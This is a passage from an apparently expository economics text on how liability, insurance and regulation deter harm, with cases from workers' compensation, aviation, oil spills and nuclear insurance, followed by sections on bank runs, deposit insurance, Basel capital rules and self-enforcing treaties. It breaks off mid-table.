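Direct regulation doesn't depend on whether a company can pay for the harm it causes, because an inspector can require a valve before the plant opens. But the regulator has to know which valve to require, and a company that obeys the rule still doesn't pay for the leaks that remain. Shavell thought liability and regulation should be combined because each has faults.

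### Deaths at work

Before 1911, an injured American worker generally had to show that his employer had been negligent to get compensation. Even then, the employer could escape liability by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident or that the victim had been careless. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which an employer pays part of the lost wages for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Under the old system, the family of a worker killed on the job received an average of about half a year's earnings, counting the many families that got nothing. In most states, the new laws gave the family between two and eight years' earnings.

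Workers' compensation seems to have reduced deaths in factories, as it should have if liability makes employers careful. The economist James Chelius compared deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that they declined under workers' compensation, after allowing for safety regulations. But when another researcher, Buffum, reanalysed the figures with more control variables, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

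The opposite happened in coal mines. Fishback found that in the 23 leading coal states between 1903 and 1930, workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate, after controlling for mining regulations, the price of coal, strikes and other factors. Buffum estimated the increase at 19%.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on the blades, and a foreman could see most of the workers at once. A coal miner worked in a remote chamber and was paid by the ton. The roof often fell on men who were finishing a load before setting new props. A supervisor might need a day to visit 60 miners, and mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to hire more supervisors. Miners also had less to lose by hurrying, because an injury would now bring some compensation. Economists call this moral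 hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss.

Fishback and Kantor acknowledge that better reporting of deaths may account for some of the rise. But deaths are hard to hide, and the explanation fits what each kind of employer could control.

Later evidence favours the view that liability saves lives overall. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation. They estimated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would rise by more than 20%. Every state had a programme by the 1980s, so they had to extrapolate from differences in benefits between workers. Their study is therefore better evidence that higher benefits went with fewer deaths than of what would happen without the programme.

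Most modern studies reviewed by Fishback and Kantor find that more generous benefits raise the rate of nonfatal injuries. Some of the increase may be extra reporting, since workers have more reason to report a sprain if they will be paid for it. Employers also gain less from preventing a sprain than a death, and workers fear sprains less.

### Aircraft makers and pilots

Small aircraft provide a better natural experiment on who can prevent accidents. Makers of private planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. By the early 1990s, Cessna and Beech had largely stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old when the act took effect.

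*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the cutoff to study pilots and owners. A plane's design was settled long before it turned 18, so the maker could do little to change its safety when liability ended. Any change in accidents therefore had to come mostly from the people who flew and maintained it. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

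In an earlier version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. The sudden change in 1994 was associated with an 11% fall in the yearly chance of an accident. When they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, they again found a fall of 9% to 12%. The effect vanished when they tested a false start date of 1987. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but the result was too imprecise to rule out chance.

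Some of the improvement came from less flying, because the researchers measured accidents per plane per year. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. The evidence that pilots also flew more carefully is weaker, because records of seat belt use and flight plans existed only for planes that had crashed. To get a more typical sample of pilots, the researchers looked separately at crashes that officials had blamed on weather alone.

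It is a little odd that pilots who risked their lives would take more care because they or their families could no longer sue. The test with the false date makes a coincidence less likely, though it doesn't show what the pilots were thinking. The study also doesn't show whether liability made manufacturers design safer planes, because it held their choices fixed to isolate the behaviour of users.

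In their model, a court can't easily give both sides the right incentive by splitting the loss. Suppose a maker and a pilot can each take a precaution that costs 3 and lowers the chance of a loss of 100 by five percentage points. If each bears half the loss, each would spend 3 to save an average of 2.5, so neither takes the precaution. If one side bears the whole loss, it has the right incentive, but the other has no incentive to take care.

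Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive, which keeps dangerous old ones in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the aircraft industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame these costs for a 90% fall in sales of new planes, which left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably caused only part of the fall.

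### Oil and toxic waste

Pollution is a simpler test of liability in one respect, because people on the shore can do almost nothing to stop a tanker running aground. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipowners and operators strictly liable for cleaning up spills and for many of the losses they caused, up to a limit based on the ship's size. The limit did not apply to gross negligence or to accidents caused by breaking federal safety rules. The act also required ships to carry proof that they could pay.

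The same act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015. Spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but comparing total volumes before and after can't show how much of the drop came from liability and how much from the hull rules.

The timing of the two measures helps somewhat to separate their effects. Liability changed for all tankers at once, while double hulls were phased in over 25 years, so they can explain little of a fall in spills in the first few years. Double hulls also only reduce the oil that escapes after a collision, whereas liability gives shipowners a reason to prevent collisions by hiring better crews. The number of groundings and collisions is therefore a better test of liability's effect than the volume of oil spilled.

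Even that test would be imperfect. The act also required companies to plan for spills, and oil companies began to inspect the tankers they hired more closely. Large tanker spills had already fallen worldwide from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine a year in the 1980s, and the trend continued after 1990 in ports where the American law did not apply. A few disasters also account for much of the total volume. The Exxon Valdez alone spilled as much oil as 1,100 10,000-gallon spills. The drop in spills is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence of how much liability contributed.

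The act's limits can be very low compared with the harm. In 2010 the act normally limited an oil company's damages for a spill from an offshore well to $75 million, on top of cleanup costs. BP waived this limit after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion, which few drilling companies could have paid.

The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste, and many states passed their own versions at different times, some with strict liability and some without. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) used these differences between states and found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases. The result appeared only when the analysis allowed for pollution affecting the law as well as the law affecting pollution. States with many spills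 may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make an effective law look useless in a simple comparison. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the finding depend on how well the statistical model describes why states changed their laws.

### Moving the danger to small firms

A large company can avoid some of its liability by paying a smaller one to do the dangerous work. Suppose a company worth 1,000 runs the chemical plant from the earlier example. It would fit the valve and face a yearly cost of 8. If it sells the plant to a firm worth 40, the new owner skips the valve and expects to pay only 4 a year. The sale saves the two firms a combined 4 a year and doubles the neighbours' expected loss from 5 to 10.

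Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, thought that moving hazardous work into small firms was especially tempting when workers fall ill many years after exposure, because a small firm can close or pay out its profits before anyone sues. In a book chapter with the same title, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a marked change in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

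This fits the theory, but small firms may multiply for other reasons. Higher liability costs can raise prices in an industry and allow new firms to enter, even if all of them are solvent. A firm that specialises in dangerous work may also be better at it. Showing that companies were escaping liability would require tracing particular hazardous tasks to owners who could not pay for the harm.

The evidence on toxic releases supports part of the argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* raises the possibility that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, specialised in riskier processes, but it does not establish that the number of small firms grew. Risky work can move to existing firms with few assets to lose.

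### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reasons to act like a safety inspector. It can visit a site, refuse to cover dangerous practices and charge careful customers less. After workers' compensation began, some insurers of American coal mines inspected the mines or studied their accident records, and lowered premiums for the safer ones. Owners responded with first-aid teams and more training. Deaths still rose, because the discounts only encouraged owners to take the precautions they could, and owners could not cheaply monitor every mine roof.

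Private insurers can also leave the market. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* describes how this happened with pollution cover after the Superfund law passed. Only a few American insurers offered such policies in 1980. By 1983 at least a dozen did, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risks. The market collapsed at the end of 1984 after reinsurers in London, who insured the insurers, withdrew. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, mostly covering small businesses such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two still covered heavy risks such as chemical plants.

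If the law requires insurance that nobody will sell, the requirement becomes a ban on the activity. Insurers are most likely to refuse to sell it when they have few past accidents to base a price on or when one accident could ruin them, and nuclear power had both problems from the start.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor makers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. Congress gave them one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the present system for large reactors, which has two layers of coverage and a cap on liability.

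Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If damages from an accident exceed that amount, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. They do not pay this money in advance. With 95 reactors, this second layer is worth about $15 billion. A further charge of up to 5% brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would then decide whether to provide more money and where it should come from.

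The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10*, as it stood in August 2026, sets these same amounts for the two layers. It also limits the shared payments to about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. Owners must prove every year that they could pay, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or evidence of sufficient cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on the owner's behalf, claim the money from the owner's property and suspend the owner's licence. These rules greatly reduce the judgment-proof problem for accidents below the cap.

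The system has never faced a very large claim. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to the biggest payments so far, about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses at the time, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

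Sharing losses across the industry gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experienced staff inspect member plants and press the weak ones to improve. But the pool also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident does $10.5 billion of harm. After the first $500 million, owners owe about $105 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident. The owner of that reactor therefore pays just over 1% of the shared bill for it, although the owner also loses a valuable plant and has to clean up the site.

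Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents it could cause. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. American rules would cap liability for a similar accident at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that the act gives victims a secure source of money and might pay them faster than ordinary lawsuits. After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

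The cap's value depends on the chance of a disaster. Suppose a disaster at one reactor would do $90 billion of harm, about $74 billion more than the cap. If the chance is one in 100,000 a year, the expected harm above the cap is about $740,000 a year. If it is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $7.4 million. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be roughly a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour at the lower chance and a tenth of a cent at the higher one. There have been too few reactor accidents to tell which is closer to the truth.

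Even without the cap, owners would not pay for all the damage, because many would go bankrupt first. Some plants also belong to limited liability companies, which shield the parent company's wealth. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for such plants. The industry receives a subsidy compared with an owner who could pay for everything, but the act may leave victims better off than ordinary bankruptcy would, because it makes other reactor owners contribute.

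For smaller reactors the subsidy is more direct. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of cover, and its liability is capped at $560 million. The federal government pays for damage between those two amounts. It also takes on the liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and tries to keep them careful with fines and criminal penalties instead.

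### What a court needs

Damages can deter harm only if a court can reach the injurer, can establish what the injurer caused and can collect the money. Let q be the chance that all of this leads to a judgment, d the amount by which care lowers the chance of harm, y what the injurer can pay, L the harm and c the cost of care. Under strict liability, care is worth its cost when

q × d × (the smaller of y and L) ≥ c

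For the chemical company, d is 0.05 and c is 3. If the company can pay the full 100, it will fit the valve only if q is at least 0.6. If it can pay only 80, q must be at least 0.75. Courts can make up for the cases they miss by awarding damages greater than the harm in the cases they catch, but only if the company can pay the larger sum.

The limits of jurisdiction are most obvious between states. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 forced farmers in Western Europe to destroy food and limit livestock sales. Their governments compensated many of them, but no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, which had joined no international agreement on nuclear liability. Companies can benefit from borders too. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American court sent the victims' claims to India. Union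 Carbide settled there in 1989 for $470 million.

Causation can be impossible to prove even when the harm is certain. Suppose a leak raises the lifetime risk of cancer among 1,000 people from 20% to 22%. About 220 of them will get cancer, of whom 200 would have got it anyway. The chance that the leak caused any particular patient's cancer is only one in 11. A court that requires each patient to show that the leak was more likely than not the cause would reject all 220 claims, and the company would pay nothing for the 20 cancers it caused.

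The limit on what an injurer can pay also distorts which precautions it takes. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, further damage adds nothing to what the company pays. A company worth 40 has a financial reason to make leaks rarer, but none to spend money on reducing the damage from a leak from 1,000 to 100. Insurance raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, because insurers also cap their cover.

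Finally, liability requires surviving claimants and courts. Heirs can sue for the dead, and governments can sue for damaged coasts, but if a catastrophe destroyed the claimants and the courts, the company responsible would pay no damages. Similarly, a faction that seizes a state and eliminates its opponents leaves nobody to penalize it. Any deterrent would have to act before the accident, through inspections, permits or an insurance premium large enough to make the company reconsider the project.

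## Bank runs, bank owners and shared capital rules

A bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to. Governments have tried to prevent this by changing what depositors gain by withdrawing and what shareholders gain by taking risks. In 1988 a dozen countries also agreed on a common capital rule, because each feared that stricter rules at home would make its banks lose business abroad.

### Why depositors run

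Suppose two people each deposit 10 in a bank, which lends out the whole 20. If both wait until the borrowers repay, each gets 12. If the bank has to sell the loans early, it gets only 15 for them. If one depositor runs (withdraws early) while the other waits, the one who runs gets 10 and the other gets 5. If both run, they get 7.5 each.

| | B waits | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 12, B gets 12 | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
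| **A runs** | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 7.5, B gets 7.5 |

This is a stag hunt. If B waits, A gets 12 by waiting and 10 by running. If B runs, A gets 5 by waiting and 7.5 by running. A should wait only if it thinks B is more than about 56% likely to wait.

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of bank runs. The bank in their model is sound, since its investments always pay off if left alone, yet a run can still destroy it. Anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots. A run also hurts borrowers, who have to abandon productive projects when the bank calls in their loans.

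Now suppose the government guarantees each depositor 10. If B runs, A gets 10 whether it waits or runs. If B waits, A gets 12 by waiting and 10 by running. Waiting is never worse than running, so A no longer has to guess what B will do. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if both wait and 5 if either runs.

An older defence against bank runs was to stop paying out. Suppose 100 people each deposit 10, and the bank's investments double in value if left alone but return only the original sum if stopped early. The bank promises 11 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 people need their money. It pays them 275, and the remaining 725 grows to 1,450, or about 19 for each person who waited. If all 100 try to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money at the 91st and the last nine get nothing. If the bank were known to stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, the others would have no reason to run,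 since they could count on their 19 if they waited. But if 35 people needed cash, ten could not get it. Insurance avoids this problem, and Diamond and Dybvig thought governments were better placed than private companies to provide it, because they can raise taxes to honour a promise of any size.

Partial deposit insurance may not prevent a bank run. In September 2007, news that the Bank of England was lending emergency money to Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, led savers to queue outside its branches. Deposit insurance then covered the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300 by waiting. The queues ended after the government guaranteed all the bank's existing deposits.

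### What insured banks did

The United States introduced federal deposit insurance under the Banking Act of 1933, initially covering up to $2,500 per depositor, according to a 2017 brief by the economists Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski. Many other countries followed much later. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, counts 20 countries with explicit schemes when Diamond and Dybvig's article appeared and 87 two decades after that.

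Insurance also removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank lends 100, of which its owners supplied 10 and depositors 90. The owners' share is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Safe loans bring back 104 for certain. Risky loans bring back 120 or 70 with equal chances, an average of 95. If we ignore interest on deposits, the owners end up with 14 from safe loans. With risky loans, they get 30 half the time and nothing the other half, when the insurer covers the 20 still owed to depositors. The owners' average is then 15, so they choose the risky loans even though those loans return less on average.

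Uninsured depositors who understood the risk would demand a promise of 110 instead of 90 to break even, because they would get back only 70 half the time. The owners' average gain from risky lending would then fall to 5, and they would prefer safe loans. If depositors are insured and don't watch the bank, a government can still change the owners' choice by making them pay more when the bank fails or put in more of their own money at the start.

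| Rule for the owners | Safe loans | Risky loans, on average | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in 10 | 14 | 15 | Risky |
| Put in 10 and owe up to 10 more if the bank fails | 14 | 10 | Safe |
| Put in 20 | 24 | 20 | Safe |

Diamond and Dybvig left this problem out of their model by assuming the bank's investments were riskless. They acknowledged that insurance could affect how much risk banks took, and expected that insurance would need to be combined with regulation.

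The best historical test comes from eight American states, mostly farming states on the Great Plains, that passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. In each scheme, member banks paid into a fund that the state did not guarantee. State-chartered banks could join, but federally chartered national banks could not. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) uses these differences to compare insured banks with uninsured ones nearby.

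In the 2016 working-paper version, they estimate that insurance raised a state bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25% relative to comparison banks. National banks in the same states lost about 14% of their deposits. Insured banks also held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in counties that gained most from the First World War, when crop prices almost doubled, and the banks lent the money to farmers. Crop prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance schemes collapsed, and depositors lost money after all.

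Nebraska and South Dakota both passed their laws in 1909, but the schemes took effect only after new legislation in 1911 and 1916 respectively. The growth in deposits came only once the funds were operating. If a farm boom had produced both the laws and the growth, the growth should have followed the 1909 laws.

This is strong evidence that insurance moved deposits. The evidence that it increased risk-taking is good but less settled. A 2015 working paper by Felipe Aldunate compared three pairs of neighbouring states and found faster deposit growth at insured banks, but no increase in risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that the paper covered too few years and states, and that most of those years fell within the wartime price boom. The insured banks were also unusually fragile, since most were small, had one office and depended on one or two crops. The schemes charged them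 very small premiums. The schemes' collapse is better evidence against cheap insurance with weak supervision than against deposit insurance in general.

Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and also found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Countries with shaky banks may be more likely to adopt insurance, which would exaggerate the effect. Calomiris and Jaremski studied American states partly to avoid this problem. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014) found that banks in countries with more generous insurance took more risk before the 2008 crisis but were more stable during it. The theory predicts both results, since the guarantee calms depositors in a panic and encourages owners to take more risk the rest of the time.

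### Making shareholders pay again

Before the 1930s, American law usually made a bank's owners bear more of the loss when it failed. Under double liability, shareholders lost their investment and could also owe the bank's creditors up to the par value of their shares, the amount printed on them. Someone who held ten shares with a par value of $100 each could owe another $1,000. This is strict liability with a ceiling, and the second row of the table shows how it can make owners prefer safe loans.

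State laws differed, so economists can compare banks under different rules. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that banks in states with double liability took less risk than banks whose shareholders could lose only their investment. But double liability did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* found that extra liability reduced failures by 30% during the Great Depression, based on a comparison of about 4,400 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states. National banks faced the same rules everywhere, so the study could use them to account for differences between the states' economies.

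States that chose double liability may have been more cautious in other ways. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, avoided this problem by comparing bankers within New England between 1867 and 1880. A husband's creditors could traditionally seize much of what his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the property of women who married after they took effect, so bankers who married later had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for bankers whose liability had fallen most, which favours the legal explanation over the possibility that those who married later were simply younger and bolder.

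Greater caution could also have left good projects without funding. Koudijs and colleagues looked at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census to see which had adopted steam power, an expensive new technology. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether local bankers had married before or after the laws. This is reassuring, but it covers only one technology in one region.

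The Cato Institute notes that other research on double liability has found mixed results. One likely reason is that the rule makes owners more careful but also protects depositors, who then watch the bank less closely. The balance between these two effects can differ from place to place.

The United States dropped double liability after thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s. Officials demanded payment from shareholders who had often lost their savings in the same collapse, and many could not pay. Over the life of the system, national banks' receivers collected only about half of what they asked for. The risk of such demands also discouraged investors from buying bank shares when banks badly needed new capital. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller concluded in a 1992 article, quoted by Reason magazine, that the money recovered "significantly benefited depositors". But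 federal insurance now protected depositors directly, so double liability no longer seemed necessary. Congress removed it from new national bank shares in 1933 and let banks end it on existing shares from 1937, and most states followed.

Together, the two reforms weakened both checks on risk, because insured depositors stopped watching their banks and owners had less to lose. Mitchener and Richardson's *Skin in the Game* traces how the change affected banks' borrowing. Governments came to rely instead on examiners and minimum capital requirements, as in the table's last row.

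### Why regulators wanted a common rule

A country that raises capital requirements alone puts its banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12% and a bank can borrow at 5%. A bank that must fund 8% of its lending with capital pays an average of 5.56% for its money, while a foreign rival with 3% capital pays 5.21%. The stricter country's bank has to charge 0.35 percentage points more for the same loan. Shareholders in a safer bank should accept a somewhat lower return, so the true gap is smaller, but large international loans often earned margins of less than half a percentage point.

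American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its debts, and other Latin American countries followed. Several of the largest American banks had lent these countries more than their own capital. Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, but American bankers replied that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held little capital and by then made over a third of the world's international loans.

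Talks in the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from a dozen countries that meets in Switzerland, had made slow progress. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common capital standard of their own and made clear that they might apply it to foreign banks operating in New York and London. Japanese banks needed both markets, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could refuse to let a thinly capitalised foreign bank buy an American one.

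In the running example, Japan's banks earned 5 from lax rules while their rivals were strict, and would earn 3 under a common rule. If they stayed lax and lost access to markets worth 3, they would earn only 2. The threat of losing access worked without any other country joining because the markets were already in New York and London. Some environmental treaties use trade penalties in a similar way.

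Japan reached terms with the two countries later in 1987, and the Basel Committee adopted the accord in July 1988. It required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. This made the standard easy to meet while Tokyo's stock market was booming, but banks lost much of that capital when the market crashed in 1990.

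Political scientists disagree about what the accord achieved. Ethan Kapstein argued that regulators shared a real problem, because a big bank's failure could spread across borders but no country wanted to handicap its own banks by acting alone. In his account, American and British power helped solve something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, trace the accord to domestic politics instead. American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who resented helping the banks, but they didn't want to hand business to foreigners, so they proposed a rule that put part of the cost on Japan. Oatley and Nabors stress that agreement came only after the United States had used its market power to rule out keeping the existing arrangement.

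David Andrew Singer studied regulators, whom legislators punish if banks fail but also if strict rules drive business abroad. A regulator under both pressures will seek an international standard, while one whose banks are growing and seem safe will not. This explains why American and British regulators pushed for a standard and Japanese regulators resisted it.

All three accounts accept that Japan agreed under pressure. They differ on whether it ended up better off than before the threat, or only better off than if it had been shut out of New York and London. Share prices offer some evidence. John Wagster (1996) found that investors in Japanese banks gained about 32% over the events that led to the accord, while investors in other countries' banks made no comparable gain. If the accord was meant to take away the Japanese banks' advantage, investors did not expect it to succeed. This is evidence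 against a simple transfer from Japan to the United States, though it is consistent with Oatley and Nabors's claim that American politicians needed something to show voters. However, the share prices come from one of the largest stock market bubbles in history, so they are a poor guide to what the regulation was worth.

### Gaming the weights

The 1988 accord gave each kind of asset a risk weight. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and rich countries' government bonds at zero. Under the 8% minimum, a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan, $4 for a $100 mortgage and none for a $100 government bond.

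Every company loan had the same weight, whether the borrower was a profitable multinational or close to bankruptcy. A loan of 100 to either needed 8 of capital, but the weaker company paid more interest, so a bank could raise its profits by replacing safe loans with risky ones and still report the same capital ratio. Banks also found ways to reduce the capital they needed while keeping the risk. A bank could sell loans of 100 to a separate company and promise to cover the first 4 of any losses. Losses above 4 were unlikely, so the bank kept nearly all the risk, but it now needed at most 4 of capital instead of 8. Lending commitments of up to a year needed no capital, so banks made many that lasted 364 days.

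Navies had done much the same by building cruisers after a treaty capped battleships. But a bank's new risks were harder to see than a new cruiser, because they were often hidden in contracts that its own regulator did not understand.

The Basel Committee responded in 2004 with a second accord, Basel II, which matched the weights more closely to risk. Large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate some of the weights. This gave the people who knew most about the loans a reason to understate the risk. In mid-2007 Northern Rock won approval to use its own models, and the weight on its mortgages fell from 50% to about 15%. The bank then announced a 30% dividend increase because it appeared to have capital to spare. Less than two months later, savers were queuing to withdraw their money.

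The 2008 crisis showed how little anyone could learn from the ratios. On 10 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported high-quality capital of about 11% of its risk-weighted assets, far above the Basel minimum of 4%. Without the weights, its shareholders' money was less than 5% of its total assets. It filed for bankruptcy five days later. Lehman relied on short-term loans from other financial companies rather than insured deposits, and those lenders refused to renew the loans. Diamond and Dybvig had pointed out in 1983 that any firm funded this way could suffer the equivalent of a bank run.

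The American insurer AIG, which the government rescued that week, had sold protection on $527 billion of loans and securities by the end of 2007. AIG told investors that about $379 billion of this was for banks, mainly in Europe, that wanted to reduce their required capital rather than their risk. AIG's promise to pay made the European banks look safer on paper, but AIG did not have to hold capital as a bank would have.

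### The latest Basel rules

A third accord, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum and added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores the risk weights. The ratio is harder to game by relabelling assets, but it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank bound only by it has a reason to choose the risky loan. Under both limits, a bank has to get around two different measures at once.

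When the Basel Committee asked banks in 2013 to assess the same hypothetical loans with their own models, their answers differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 the committee limited the use of models. Under the new standards, if the standard formula requires capital of 8, a bank cannot use its models to reduce the requirement below 5.8.

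The Basel Committee cannot make countries adopt its standards, and the United States has been slow to adopt these. Its regulators first proposed them in July 2023, and banks campaigned against the plan. The March 2026 package was a second full attempt, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the American law firm Simpson Thacher. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), by the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, would stop the largest banks from using internal models for credit risk, which is stricter than the international standard. But the package would lower the total capital that large banks need. The Chinese financial site CFi puts the cut at about 5%, compared with a possible rise of 20% under an earlier version. The regulators had also loosened the leverage standard for the largest banks from April 2026, which the Federal Reserve said would reduce their holding companies'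 required capital by less than 2%.

One part of the proposed package would make medium-sized banks count falls in the value of their bonds in their capital ratios, with a five-year transition from 2027, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). The rules had let Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank of this size, leave such losses out. It had bought long-term government-backed bonds, which carried low risk weights because the borrowers were almost certain to repay, and the bonds lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, by then $250,000, and in March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The regulators closed the bank and then protected all its depositors, insured or not.

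On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed's board scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. According to Fox Rothschild's account of the proposal, final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, which would be around the middle of 2027 if the board adopted them in December.

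The European Union applied most of the 2017 standards from January 2025 but postponed the part on banks' trading, citing the need for fair competition with American banks. The same month, Britain's regulator delayed its start by a year, to January 2027, and said it wanted to see what the United States would do. In 1987 the two countries with the biggest financial markets threatened to shut out banks that held too little capital. The United States, which has the most market power, is now among the last to adopt the standards, and other countries have little to threaten it with.

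## Treaties that make staying out costly

The United States and Britain could push Japan into a common capital rule because they controlled access to New York and London. Most treaties start without such powerful members. No court can order a state to join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave by giving notice. A treaty that requires real sacrifices therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to join and comply even though no higher authority can compel it to.

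### Ten countries and a trade rule

Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Cutting pollution costs a country 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 4, so none does. Yet each would gain 5 if all ten cut, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

Threats to retaliate work less well here than between two rivals. Suppose all ten countries cut pollution and agree to start polluting again if anyone leaves. When one country leaves, the other nine still gain 4 each by continuing to cut, so they have no reason to carry out the threat. The country that left now gains 9 without cutting, up from 5. Others can leave for the same reason until only six members remain, gaining 1 each. If one of those six left, the other five would only break even and could stop cutting at no loss, so all six have a reason to stay.

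If 100 countries shared the sea, full cooperation would be worth 95 to each of them, but the treaty would still have only six members. Using two more general models, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) similarly concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) objects to the folk theorem, under which patient countries seem able to achieve more, because it assumes nobody will renegotiate after a violation, though real governments often do. He adds that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because deterring countries from free riding (enjoying the others' efforts without contributing) then takes harsh penalties, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

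A trade rule can change this. Suppose trade with each partner is worth 1 to a country, and treaty members trade only with other members. Outsiders can still trade among themselves.

| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

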